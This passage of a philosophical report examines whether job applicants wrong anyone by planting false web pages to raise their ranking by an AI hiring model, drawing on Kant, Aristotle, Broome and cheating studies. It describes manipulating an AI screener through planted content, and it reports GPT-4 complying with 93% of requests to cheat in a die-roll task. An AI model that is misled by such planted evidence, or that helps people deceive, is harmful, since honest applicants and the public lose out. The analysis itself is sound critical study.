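The displaced applicant loses his interview and any chance of the post. The agency wastes some time if it interviews someone who didn't belong on the shortlist, and loses much more if it appoints her and she does the job badly. The people who use its services then suffer too, because their cases take longer or go wrong more often, though they are unlikely to connect a late payment with a false web page.

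Later applicants are worse off if the agency reacts by demanding proof of everything. Checking each person for fifteen minutes would add fifty hours of work to a competition with 200 applicants, and federal hiring is already slow. Honest people who can't easily prove what they have done, such as someone whose former employer has closed, may also miss out on jobs.

### Adding up the chances

Suppose 200 people apply for two posts and the agency interviews the ten whom the model ranks highest. Each of the ten has the same 0.2 chance of getting a post. One applicant ranked outside the top ten plants a false page, which moves her into the top ten. The person who was tenth drops to eleventh and gets no interview, so his chance falls from 0.2 to zero. Hers rises from zero to 0.2, and nobody else's changes.

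Now suppose that twenty applicants from outside the top ten all plant pages and outrank all the honest applicants. Only ten of the twenty can get interviews. If each is equally likely to get one, each has a 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 chance of getting a post, and the honest applicants have no chance.

| | Honest applicants originally in the top ten | Each deceiver | All chances added together |
|---|---|---|---|
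| Nobody deceives | 0.2 each | – | 2 |
| One applicant deceives | 0.2 each for nine, 0 for the tenth | 0.2 | 2 |
| Twenty applicants deceive | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |

The applicants' chances always add up to two because the agency always fills two posts. Deception shifts chances from some people to others without reducing the total, even when the deceivers take every interview. We could ask whether the rival needs the job more than the deceiver does, but the deceiver may be the one who is behind with her rent. To show that the deception does more harm than good, a critic would have to show that it led to a worse appointment or caused damage beyond this competition. Otherwise the objection has to be that the chances went to the wrong people, which is a point about fairness.

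The twenty deceivers also have an excuse that the single deceiver lacks. Each can truthfully say she made no difference to the honest applicants, since the other nineteen would have filled all ten interviews without her. Yet together they shut out ten people. Sidgwick used a comparison that seems to support their excuse. An army marching over a bridge may break it, but it doesn't follow that one traveller crossing it does any damage.

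The excuse is weaker if she didn't know how many others were deceiving. With nine or fewer others, her page would have taken an interview from an honest applicant. If she thought there was a one in ten chance of at least ten others, the loss she could expect to cause was 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of a post, nearly the 0.2 she would have caused alone. Sidgwick accepted that an act could be right even if it would be disastrous for everyone to do it, but only if the person had good reason to believe that few others would do the same. Many applicants already hide text in their résumés, so she could hardly be confident of that.

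### Worse appointments and less reliable evidence

Suppose a typical honest interviewee would handle 100 cases a week as an official, and a typical deceiver would handle 90. One deceiver has a 0.2 chance of a post, so the public can expect to lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 cases a week. If twenty deceivers take all the interviews, both posts go to deceivers, and the public loses 20 cases a week. The deceivers' gains may balance their rivals' losses, but no gain in this calculation offsets the public's loss.

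The argument fails if she would do the job just as well. Hiring models rank applicants imperfectly, and the eleventh applicant may be as able as the tenth. If she is weaker, interviewers may notice, in which case her chance is below 0.2, the other nine interviewees each gain a little, and the public loses less. The tenth applicant still loses his whole chance.

Planting pages also makes honest evidence less useful. Suppose twenty of the applicants have won awards and have web pages saying so. If no one plants anything, every award page the model finds is true. One false page reduces the share of true ones to about 95%, and twenty false pages reduce it to half. A sensible agency would then give awards less weight, and the twenty real winners would get less credit. The first false page lowers the share by nearly five percentage points and the twentieth by just over one. So a lone deceiver can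 do some damage, unlike the traveller on the bridge, although one page would make little difference among all the pages that a large agency's model reads.

This damage can happen even if nobody discovers the lie. Sidgwick concluded that, for a utilitarian, an act might conceivably be right in secret when it would be wrong in the open, though he added that it was better for most people not to believe this. But secrecy protects only people's confidence in the award pages, not the pages' accuracy. An agency that goes on trusting them will go on making worse choices. If officials notice that highly ranked applicants often disappoint them, they may also stop trusting the screening without ever learning what went wrong.

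### Fairness to the displaced applicant

The tenth applicant will say that the interview should have been his, and probably won't complain about the average number of cases per week. In The Conversation, Wilkinson likewise doubts whether people are entitled to what they gain by lying to a chatbot.

John Broome (1991), in *Fairness*, offers a theory of what such entitlements require. He argues that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. He defines a claim as a reason to give someone a good, where that reason is also a duty owed to the person. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* gives the example of needing an onion for dinner. Hardly anyone owes you one, though a neighbour you have helped in the past might. Similarly, the agency doesn't owe anyone an interview just because they need work. But it invited people to apply and told them how it would judge them,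 so it plausibly owes each of them an assessment on those terms, and the best qualified have the strongest claims.

For goods that can't be divided, such as an interview, Broome suggests a lottery in which people with stronger claims have better chances. If two applicants with claims of strength 10 and 9 were competing for the last interview, their chances would be 10/19 and 9/19, or about 0.53 and 0.47. The deceiver might welcome this, because if she was eleventh on merit, her claim was nearly as strong as the tenth applicant's, yet the ranking gave her no chance.

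The philosopher Brad Hooker thinks the stronger claim should simply win. If you need some medicine to save your life and I need it to save my little finger, he sees nothing unfair in giving it to you without a lottery. Piller agrees about such unequal cases, and argues that Broome's theory can too, but he thinks a lottery is a good idea when the claims are nearly equal. Neither view supports the deceiver. She took the interview outright rather than raising her chance of it to 0.47, left the tenth applicant with nothing, and did nothing for anybody else below the line.

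Fairness also explains what is wrong when twenty people deceive and the chances still add up to two. People with weaker claims share all the chances, and the applicants with the strongest claims have none.

But Broome's theory concerns only how well the agency satisfies each claim compared with the others. If the agency cancelled the competition and interviewed nobody, it would have treated everyone with perfect fairness by that standard, and the tenth applicant would still be unhappy. Broome says that claims ought to be satisfied as well as treated proportionally, but he doesn't count satisfying them as part of fairness. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, do. They distinguish claims that depend on comparison with other people from absolute claims, such as a lender's claim to repayment. A claim to an interview depends on who else has applied, but the claim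 to an honest assessment could be absolute, since the agency owes that to each applicant whoever the others are.

It is less clear that an appeal to fairness is still harm-based. Broome called unfairness an individual harm. He reasoned that a claim is a duty owed to a particular person, so that person suffers when others get more than their share. On this view, a defender of the harm-based account can count unfairness as a loss and weigh it against the others. But in *On Fairness and Claims*, Tomlin (2012) argues that if fairness is only the proportional satisfaction of claims, nobody has a claim to fair treatment as such, and unfair treatment does not wrong the people subjected to it.

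The rival who has already accepted a better job no longer has any use for the interview, but the deceiver has still treated him unfairly. If we say that the unfairness harms him anyway, we are using "harm" to mean something other than a setback to his interests. It is clearer to say that unfairness is a separate wrong that usually comes with harm. It doesn't require deception, since an official who openly moved his cousin up the list would be just as unfair to the tenth applicant.

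### What a government agency owes the public

The owner of a private firm can often give a job to her nephew, and other applicants can complain of little more than wasted time. Government agencies have less freedom. Under US law, they should choose people for their ability, knowledge and skills after fair and open competition. OPM's *Guidance on Agency Leadership Involvement in Implementing the Merit Hiring Plan* (2026) repeats that agencies must follow merit-system principles when they approve selections.

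People who depend on a public agency have a special interest in whether its AI is deceived. A customer who gets bad service from a shop can go to another one, but somebody waiting for a benefit or a permit usually has only one office to deal with, and also pays for it through taxes. Government Executive (2026), reporting on OPM's advice about AI, quoted Starr as saying, "We owe job applicants and taxpayers a faster, better hiring process". He was arguing for more use of AI, but planted data will make hiring slower if an agency checks every claim and lead to worse choices if it checks none.

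If the agency appoints on merit only for the public's sake, however, the tenth applicant may have no claim of his own. A city looks for the best engineer to design a bridge because people will drive over it, not as a favour to engineers. On Broome's definition, a duty owed only to the drivers gives the engineers no claim. The requirement of fair and open competition suggests that the agency also owes applicants something, but this may not give them much legal protection. Kupor's memorandum on AI in federal hiring states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. It tells agencies to keep existing procedures for requesting reconsideration of an adverse eligibility decision, but someone who met every requirement and came eleventh may have no such decision to challenge.

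What the agency owes the public can differ from what it owes an applicant. An example is veterans' preference, which gives former members of the armed forces an advantage in federal hiring. Kupor requires agencies to verify that rankings made with AI apply the preference correctly. Suppose that a deceiver displaces a veteran who ranked tenth partly because of the preference, and that she would do the job as well as he would. The public still gets an equally able employee, but the veteran loses a place that the rules gave him for his service. Broome mentions a debt of gratitude as one source of claims.

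Public hiring also depends on people believing it is open to them. If honest applicants think that people get shortlisted by planting the best pages, some of them will stop applying, and the agency will have a weaker field to choose from. The deceiver contributes to this only if people hear what she did. But news of one faked career in a government office can spread widely, and people who have no choice about dealing with the office may start to doubt the other officials there.

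### Harm in the variant cases

In the failed case, the filter discards the pages and no rival loses a place. If only actual harm could make an act wrong, she would have done nothing wrong, and neither would a drunk driver who got home safely. Counting expected harm avoids this result. If she thought the filter missed three false pages in ten, she could expect the tenth applicant to lose 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 of a post.

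One objection is that a merely expected loss harms nobody, so the wrong must be in the applicant's mind, which would make this an agent-based account. The best reply is Mill's distinction between intention and motive. He held that an act's morality depends on what the person intends to do, not on the feeling that makes her want to do it, unless that feeling changes what she does. Whether the applicant wants the job out of vanity or to support her parents, she intends to get an interview using false evidence. This is still wrong because other people stand to lose by it. Failed attempts also do actual harm. The agency pays for the filter because people plant pages, and any filter that discards false pages will sometimes discard true ones, which harms the honest applicants they describe.

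The smear case has an identifiable victim. If the false page moves him from tenth to eleventh, he loses a 0.2 chance of a post, and the person who was eleventh gains it. The applicant responsible for the smear might be fortieth and gain nothing. The victim loses the same chance as the tenth applicant does in the standard case, so it is puzzling that the smear seems so much worse. This is partly because the page stays on the web, where other employers and the victim's neighbours may read it. He could lose friends as well as jobs, and no one else would gain those friends.

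Suppose instead that the smear doesn't affect the model's output and nobody else reads it. Many people would say that she has still wronged him by choosing him and writing lies about him. A defender of the harm-based account can treat this as another failed attempt, wrong because of the risk to his reputation. But the defender has to accept that choosing a victim makes no difference in itself, so taking an interview from whoever happens to be tenth is just as bad if the expected losses are equal.

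In the correcting case, the deception may do some good. Suppose a fair assessment would put the applicant eighth, the model puts her fortieth, and her false page lifts her to eighth. The person who was tenth drops to eleventh, where a fair assessment would have put him, so the agency interviews the right ten people. Judged only by the results of this competition, she has done nothing wrong. Anyone who thinks she still shouldn't have invented an award will conclude that harm doesn't fully explain why the deception is wrong.

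Mill would appeal to general rules at this point. He compared them to the almanac that sailors take to sea with the calculations already done. People can't work out the consequences of every act, so they rely on rules that experience has taught them. A rule that let applicants correct their own rankings would attract everyone who felt undervalued. If ten people used it and only three were right, the other seven could take interviews from people with better claims.

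One objection is that this applicant is one of the three, and that following a rule seems pointless when breaking it would do more good. Sidgwick held that if an exception is right for one person, it is right for everyone in similar circumstances. That would allow an exception for applicants who are right about their own merits, but an applicant can't reliably tell whether she is one of them. Her page may also outlast the competition. If the next agency's model assesses her fairly, the invented award would lift her above better-qualified people.

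General rules help much less in the unused case, where nobody uses the ranking and the applicant knows it. A simple rule against planting pages makes sense because applicants often can't tell a trial from a real competition. But this applicant can, and a rule with an exception for people in her position would do no more damage than letting voters lie about a secret ballot. Even if all 200 applicants planted pages during the trial, nobody would lose a post, an interview or a reliable source of information, provided they took the pages down before a working model could find them. Leaving aside any effect on her own habits, the harm-based account gives no reason to object. Those who still feel she has behaved badly will think the account has missed something. Its defenders can reply that we carry the feeling over from cases where false pages do hurt people.

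## The agent-based account and the deceiver

In the unused case, the applicant invents an award and publishes it where it can't lose anybody a job. If she has still acted wrongly, the fault must lie in her. On the agent-based account, the fault always lies in her, even when she also harms other people. Supporters disagree about what the fault is. Immanuel Kant thought a liar violates a duty to herself, Aristotle treated truthfulness as a trait of character, and the American philosopher Michael Slote judges acts by the motives they express.

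### Kant on the duty to oneself

Kant discussed lying in the Doctrine of Virtue, the second part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Zanchet, in *Towards a Holistic View of Self-Deception in Kant's Moral Psychology*, quotes him as calling it the "greatest violation" of a person's duty to himself as a moral being. Kant held that an untruth is a lie in law only if it violates someone else's rights, but in ethics he counted any deliberate untruth in expressing one's thoughts as a lie, even if it harmed no one. He thought a liar was at fault even when acting frivolously or out of kindness.

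Kant reasoned that a human being is both a natural creature, with wants and a voice, and a moral being who can act on principles. Speech lets people tell one another what they think. A liar uses her voice as what Kant called a "speaking machine", which produces useful words regardless of what she thinks. He concluded that she therefore treats herself as a mere means and throws away her dignity.

This seems far too severe for an ordinary fib. On Zanchet's interpretation of Kant, the liar fails to regard herself as someone who acts on principles she has given herself. Zanchet rejects another explanation, that Kant thought lying was wrong because it went against the natural purpose of speech, which is to communicate thoughts. That would be a weak argument, since people do nothing wrong when they use their teeth to open packets rather than to chew.

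It is uncertain whether the applicant lies in Kant's sense. He defined a lie as deliberately saying the opposite of what one thinks when communicating one's thoughts "to someone". If she wrote the pages only for the model, and a model isn't someone, she may not have communicated with anybody. It might also matter that she doesn't want any human to read them. *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) points out that Kant left the intention to deceive out of his central definitions, and apparently thought people could lie without it. In that case, he could agree with Shiffrin that a false page the applicant publishes under her own name is a lie. But the same work also quotes him as writing that a lie requires a second person whom the liar intends to deceive. The applicant intends to deceive only the officials, and she tells them nothing.

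A Cambridge University Press publication illustrates the difference between lying and deceiving with a joke by the French diplomat Talleyrand, who said that Cardinal Mazarin deceived people but never lied, whereas Prince Metternich always lied but never deceived anyone. The applicant who gets an interview through a ranking may be more like Mazarin, but Kant's argument is about people like Metternich, who lie.

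Kant's idea of an inner lie fits her better. One of his examples is a man who finds he has no belief in God but professes it anyway, because he has persuaded himself that it can do no harm and might be useful. An applicant does much the same when she tells herself that she is only feeding a machine, although she knows that somebody will lose an interview. Kant thought inner lies were even worse than outer ones, because they make the liar contemptible in her own eyes.

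The failed case is no better than the standard case on this view, because the filter doesn't change what she wrote or what she told herself. In the unused case, she can truthfully tell herself that nobody will lose anything, so she need not tell an inner lie. Whether she has violated a duty to herself then depends on whether the page is an outer lie. If it is, Kant would condemn it even if she meant it as a joke.

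### Aristotle on truthfulness

Aristotle was less severe. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he placed the truthful person between the boaster, who claims admirable things he lacks, and the self-deprecator, who plays down what he has. The truthful person is truthful in speech and in life even when nothing depends on it, because that is his character, and Aristotle expected him to be still more truthful when something does.

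Aristotle also thought some boasters were worse than others. A man who boasts for no reason is more foolish than bad. Boasting to win honour is not very blameworthy, but doing it for money is uglier. He observed that people who boast for gain claim abilities that are useful to others and whose absence is hard to detect, such as skill in medicine or prophecy. An invented award and an invented job at a plausible employer fit this description well.

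The applicant in the standard case is therefore a boaster for gain. So is the applicant in the failed case, because Aristotle held that a person's choice makes him a boaster. In the unused case, the answer depends on why she plants the pages. She is being foolish if she does it for fun, but she is already a boaster for gain if she is practising for a real competition next month.

But one false page doesn't show what kind of person she is. An honest person can act out of character, and Aristotle distinguished between doing something unjust and being an unjust person. We could say instead that an act is wrong if an honest person wouldn't do it. But an honest person might agree to plant a false page to help the agency test its filter. To explain why an honest person would agree to that but refuse to plant one to get an interview, we have to mention something besides honesty, such as the agency's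 consent or the other applicants.

Aristotle said that he wasn't discussing people who are truthful in their agreements or in other matters of justice, because that belonged to a different virtue. The applicant's main fault in the standard case may therefore be injustice, committed by boasting.

### Slote on motives

Slote uses "agent-based" more strictly than this report does. In *Morals from Motives* (2001), he argues that whether an act is right or wrong depends entirely on the motives behind it. He therefore doesn't apply the term to Aristotle, whose virtuous person does something because it is already noble. Slote counts caring about other people as a good motive, and malice and indifference to others as bad ones.

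Wanting a job is neither caring nor malicious. In the standard case, the applicant's motives are bad because she doesn't mind who loses the interview. She can't excuse herself by saying that she never thought about the other applicants, because Slote holds that people who really care about others try to find out how their acts will affect those people. The failed case is equally bad, since the filter doesn't affect her motives.

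In the unused case, nobody loses out, so there is nobody for her to be indifferent to. If she acts out of boredom, Slote's theory gives little reason to call the act wrong, as does the harm-based account. If she wants to expose a weak filter before it affects anyone, she acts well. But if she is practising for a real competition, she already has the indifference that was wrong in the standard case, although nobody can lose out because of it yet.

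### The robot at the door

Neil Van Leeuwen, a philosopher at Georgia State University, uses a puzzle on Philosophy Talk to test whether Kant's view applies to machines at all. He adapted it from a standard objection to Kant, in which a Nazi officer asks a householder whether he is sheltering anyone. In Van Leeuwen's version, a robot comes looking for people in hiding. If the householder tells the robot the truth, humans raid the house, but the robot does not report a denial.

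Van Leeuwen sent the puzzle to three Kant scholars, Allen Wood, Eric Wilson and Anna Wehofsits, and discussed their replies in *Kant on Lying to Robots, Part II* (2020). All three said that Kant didn't count every falsehood as a lie. Wood and Wilson added that Kant was explaining what is morally at stake when people say false things, not offering a formula for deciding cases, and that people still have to judge for themselves what to do. Wood also warned against drawing general principles from unlikely situations. None of the three gave a definite answer about the robot.

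From their replies, Van Leeuwen identified two duties that a falsehood can violate, the speaker's duty to herself and her duty to uphold the system of law. The second applies especially to declarations in a legal setting, such as testimony under oath. He thought the householder had no such duty to the robot, because laws that punish a family for its ethnicity don't belong to a system worth upholding. As for the householder's duty to himself, Van Leeuwen admitted he would find it somewhat degrading to have to lie to a robot, but suspected the situation was to blame. He concluded that Kant might permit the falsehood if the reason was good enough for the householder to have a clear conscience.

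A government hiring model is part of a very different system. The agency uses it to fill a public post on merit, under rules worth upholding even if they work slowly, so the applicant can't use the householder's excuse. Her duty to the legal order is clearest if she also lists the award on her application form and certifies that the form is true, because she is then making a declaration to the agency. Her web page is not such a declaration, but she publishes it to defeat the same rules.

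This duty also applies in the automatic case, where no official forms a belief about her. She owes it to the system of law, so it doesn't require a deceived person. The duty hardly applies in the unused case, because the trial doesn't decide who gets a public post.

Van Leeuwen's test of a clear conscience is harder to use. The householder could explain his reason to any decent person, while the applicant could hardly explain hers to the person whose interview she took. But she may still have a clear conscience if she has convinced herself that everybody does it. Kant's account of inner lies suggests that a clear conscience is worth little when the person has worked to get it.

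### Whether people cheat machines more readily

Aristotle's truthful person would behave the same way with a person as with a machine, but many people don't. The experiment Wilkinson mentions in his article about chatbots comes from *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2018), in which Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche asked 468 people, recruited from two universities in Zurich, to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results. Each successful toss they reported earned them two Swiss francs, and nobody could check. Some reported to an experimenter by voice call or text chat. Others filled in an online form or called an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices.

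The researchers couldn't tell whether any particular person had cheated, but they could estimate how much cheating there was in each group. An honest group should report about half its tosses as successful. Let *m* be the proportion of unsuccessful tosses that people falsely report as successful, and *p* the proportion of all tosses they report as successful. Then:

p = 0.5 + 0.5m, so m = 2p − 1

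| How people reported | Tosses reported as successful (p) | Estimated cheating rate (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call to a person | 53.8% | 7.6% |
| Text chat with a person | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Call to a recorded voice | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Online form | 61.7% | 23.4% |

The threefold difference that Wilkinson cites is between the form and the voice call. A recorded human voice had little effect, and people who typed to a person cheated about half as much as people who typed into a form.

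Maréchal and colleagues think people cheat less when reporting to a person because they want to look honest. If everyone had told the truth, about 5.5% would have reported eight or more successes. Among those who reported to a person, 8.4% did, compared with 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Scores of six or seven, which are less suspicious, were about equally common in both groups. In a second experiment, participants could choose between the call and the form. For each extra success they had claimed in an earlier round, they were about four percentage points more likely to choose the form.

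The researchers collected the data for the first experiment in 2013 and 2014, and neither machine was an AI system that could respond to what people told it. This matters because *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites studies in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar that seemed aware of the situation than they did alone, even if it couldn't intervene. A recruitment chatbot that asks follow-up questions might therefore discourage deception more than a form does, though a model that silently reads web pages probably wouldn't.

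In every version of the experiment, participants knew that the same researchers were paying, so cheating through the form did them as much harm as cheating in person. The form only spared participants from reporting a lucky score to somebody who might doubt it. On Aristotle's view, people who cheated only when they used the form were not truthful to begin with, because they had been behaving honestly for the sake of how they looked.

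In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied people who cheat through machines. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. When they reported the numbers themselves, 95% were honest. When they had to write rules telling a machine what to report for each roll, about 75% were. About half were honest when they chose example data to train the machine, and only about 15% when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The last figure may understate honesty, because the researchers counted anyone who moved the dial at all from full accuracy as at least a partial cheat.

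The participants resembled the applicant in one way, though they weren't deceiving these machines. The dial let them ask for profit without saying anything false. She never tells an official that she won an award, because the model turns her page into a ranking. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that using AI creates "a convenient moral distance" between people and their actions.

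When participants gave their instructions in ordinary language, Köbis and colleagues found no clear evidence that they asked a machine to cheat more often than they asked a human. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that people feel freer to be dishonest whenever a machine is involved. The machines were much more likely to comply, though. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, GPT-4 complied with 93% of requests to cheat fully in the die-roll task, while human assistants complied with 42%.

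### Whether the habit spreads

Wilkinson worries that people who adopt a lower standard of honesty for chatbots may become less honest in the rest of their lives. In The Conversation, he also suggests that practising honesty makes people less tempted to lie. If he is right, the applicant in the unused case may be weakening her resistance to planting pages when doing so would affect other people.

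Neither the coin-toss study nor the delegation study tested this. Both show how people behave while a machine is involved, but the researchers didn't track how participants later behaved toward other people.

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, did study what happens afterwards, but only for cooperation. In two experiments with 4,171 people in total, each participant played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a bot and others that it was a human, but a program made the partner's choices in both groups. Everyone then played ten more rounds with a new partner who really was human.

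Participants who thought they had played with a bot cooperated less with the human. In the first experiment, their odds of cooperating in a given round were about half those of the other group. But they were also more likely to suspect that their human partner wasn't real, which might have explained the difference. In the second experiment, the two groups were equally suspicious, and the odds were still about a quarter lower. People who expected to play with a bot reported less empathy for their partner, which seemed to explain part of the effect.

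This is some evidence that dealing with machines can affect how people treat one another, at least a few minutes later, but not that mistreating a machine does so. Harrell and Traeger adjusted for how cooperatively each participant had played in the first game, and those who had been paired with a bot were still less cooperative in the second. So the effect came at least partly from having a bot as a partner, and even a completely honest user of a recruitment chatbot might be affected. None of these studies shows that deceiving a machine makes anyone less honest with people.

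### Games, motives and habits

Plenty of people deceive machines, or try to, without showing any vice. A poker player who bluffs a computer opponent wants it to respond as though she had better cards. If it were wrong to be willing to deceive a machine, there would be something wrong with her.

A supporter of the agent-based account can reply that she would bluff her best friend too, since the game allows it. But some harmless cases occur outside games. A man at home might tell his phone's voice assistant that he is the king of France, to see how it responds. He isn't following the rules of a game, but he is only pretending, and someone who overheard him wouldn't think he meant it.

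The applicant's page in the unused case looks serious, since it is on the public web and says that a real person won an award. Somebody might come across it and believe it, which seems to distinguish her from the man with the phone. If she put the page on a closed test server that only the trial model could reach, and took it down afterwards, it would be hard to say what vice she had shown. Kant might still object that she had used herself as a speaking machine, but then he would have to object to the man with the phone too, or explain why one of them was only pretending.

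T. M. Scanlon raises a more general difficulty in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), where he argues that a person's reasons for acting usually don't determine whether the act is permissible, although they affect what it means and what we should think of the person. A man who returns a lost wallet only because he hopes for a reward has done what he ought to do, even if we don't admire him for it. To decide whether he may keep the wallet, he should think about its owner rather than his own motives. Scanlon could say that if two people plant identical pages during a trial, one to test the filter and the other out of spite towards the agency, their acts are equally permissible if the effects are the same, though we would think worse of the second person.

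Part of the reply is that deception is always intentional, so the applicant's intention is part of what she did. But this applies only to the intention to deceive. The two testers both intend the model to take in something false, but they differ in why they want it to.

Slote replies with an example from Sidgwick, a prosecutor who does his job out of malice. Slote denies that his theory requires the prosecutor to drop the case. He says that dropping it would probably show too little concern for the public, and that the prosecutor could recognise his malice and let a colleague take over. This reply works for the prosecutor because somebody else can do the job, but it is less convincing for the man with the wallet, who ought to return it whatever his motives. Scanlon seems to be right that we can judge many acts without knowing the motive, so Slote's theory is more useful for explaining blame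 than for deciding what people may do.

If deceiving machines is wrong because the habit spreads to people, the agent-based account has turned into the harm-based account, because the concern is now harm to those people. Kant argued in this way that cruelty to animals dulls a person's sympathy, which is useful to morality in dealing with other people, and he described the duty to avoid such cruelty as a duty to oneself. A utilitarian could accept the argument and count the people who would suffer later. Whether it applies to the applicant would then depend on evidence about how habits spread, and that evidence is thin.

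An agent-based theorist can say instead that dishonesty is a flaw even if it never spreads. We can test this by imagining an applicant who deceives trial models for fun all her life but is always honest with people. Aristotle might think that she lacks a proper love of truth. Others may think her hobby is odd but not wrong. Anyone who no longer objects to her was worried that she might later deceive people.

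### Describing the fault without the other applicants

It is hard to say what is wrong with the applicant in the standard case without mentioning anyone else. Her willingness to write false things doesn't explain it, because novelists are willing to do that too. She wants an interview she isn't entitled to, but she isn't entitled to it because other people have a better claim. Slote's indifference has to be indifference to somebody. Aristotle can call her a boaster without mentioning her rivals, but he has to appeal to justice to explain why taking the last interview is worse than showing off.

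Kant comes closest to describing a fault that concerns only the deceiver. In his view, she misuses her power of speech and may be lying to herself. But she would be lying to herself about whether anyone will lose by what she does. If we leave out the other applicants and the officials, she is still careless about the truth, and perhaps vain. Those are real faults, but they are about as serious in the unused case as in the standard case, and hardly anyone thinks the two cases are equally bad.

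This doesn't reduce the agent-based account to the harm-based one, because a person can be willing to displace others when there is nobody to displace. Suppose the agency's website states clearly that the model is on trial, but the applicant doesn't read the notice. She plants her pages believing they will push somebody off the shortlist. Nobody loses anything, and anyone who had read the notice would have expected no loss. If expected harm depends on the information available to her, the harm-based account gives little reason to fault her for trying. But her attitude to the other applicants is the same as in the standard case, and if one of them found out, he would have good reason not to trust her.

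The same attitude helps to explain why the smear case seems worse than its effects on the shortlist would suggest. An applicant who writes lies about a particular man wants him to do badly, whereas one who lifts herself into the top ten doesn't care which rival drops out and would be just as pleased if he found a better job and withdrew.

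## When an applicant might be justified

So far, the applicant has planted false pages only because she wants the job. Real applicants who try to manipulate hiring models often give better reasons. Some say that the software is unfair, that employers started using machines first, or that nobody would read their applications otherwise. Writers on privacy add that it is sometimes acceptable to mislead a system to protect oneself from it.

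### An unfair or arbitrary model

An applicant might say that she owes honesty only to a process that treats her fairly. If the model ranks people by things that have nothing to do with the job, the tenth applicant holds his place by luck, so she takes nothing from him that he earned. Recent tests of language models give this argument some support.

A screening model should at least recognise the better of two candidates. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of invented résumés in which one candidate had all the other's qualifications plus one to three more relevant ones. Nine language models could choose a candidate or abstain. When the better candidate had one extra qualification, the models picked that candidate in 44% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model and on which AI had written the résumés. With three extra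 qualifications, the best models were right about 99% of the time. Most errors were abstentions rather than choices of the weaker candidate. An abstention does little harm if a person then reads both résumés.

The way a résumé is written also affects its score. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote up 102 invented candidates in five ways, including bullet points, continuous prose and text scrambled as if by file conversion, and discarded versions that changed the facts. Six open models then scored each résumé on its own. Putting two candidates' résumés into a new form changed the result of comparing their scores in 28.5% to 45.6% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these changes corrected a mistake and others only turned a tie into a preference, so the figures aren't error rates. The models are also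 much smaller than the leading ones.

Even the order of the résumés can matter. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four open models 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. All four picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. One of the models, MiniMax-M3, lowered its average score for a software engineer from 72 to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications from the résumé. Yet when they asked it only whether to shortlist the engineer, it recommended doing so every time.

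Bias is a more serious fault than inconsistency because it disadvantages the same people each time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of applications that differed only in the name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. Over 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) recommended a phone interview for the White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Nine of the 13 later models favoured the Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. In the Indian study, Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference between surnames associated with protected castes and tribes and other surnames.

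If the agency's model has all these faults, it is unreliable for everyone, including the tenth applicant, who may also have lost several places because of it. If its choices between similar candidates are close to random, the ranking works like a lottery, and somebody who plants a page is rigging it.

An applicant also can't infer much from her rejection. Suppose 200 people apply for ten interviews and the model gives three to the wrong people. Only three of the 190 rejected applicants, or 1.6%, should have had an interview. Each rejected applicant knows things about herself that this figure doesn't take into account, but many will be sure that they are among the three.

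An applicant from a group that the model marks down has a better excuse, because her reason for thinking her rank is too low doesn't depend on her opinion of herself. But she needs to know whether the agency's model is biased against her group. If she relied on findings about GPT-3.5-turbo, she might be correcting for a bias that the agency's model doesn't have, and that model might even favor her group.

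### What Mobley v. Workday has established

These studies tested general-purpose language models outside any employer's hiring process, but *Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that employers use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says that companies using its systems rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He and the other plaintiffs argue that Workday's screening tools put applicants at a disadvantage because of race, sex, age or disability, whether or not anyone intended this.

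In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let most of the plaintiffs' latest complaint go ahead, including claims under California law by people who live outside the state. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, stressed that this was not a ruling on the merits. The plaintiffs then asked her to let them sue on behalf of everyone in their position. Another episode reported that the plaintiffs' experts had found disparities of more than 18 standard deviations in the rejection of Black applicants. A gap of that many standard deviations is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it isn't necessarily large. With a million applicants in each group and a rejection rate of about 90%, a difference of less than one percentage point would reach 18 standard deviations.

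On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the request. It also asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had already joined the age discrimination claim. She had not ruled on that when Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) appeared. Workday says that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its tools scored most of these people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it also says that 112 employers had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 hadn't, yet the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from both groups. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

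If Workday is right about those 500 employers, many applicants who blame a model for their rejection were never assessed by one. If the plaintiffs are right, they have a strong complaint and are making it against the company they hold responsible. An applicant who plants a false page harms another applicant instead of that company.

### Whether employers began it

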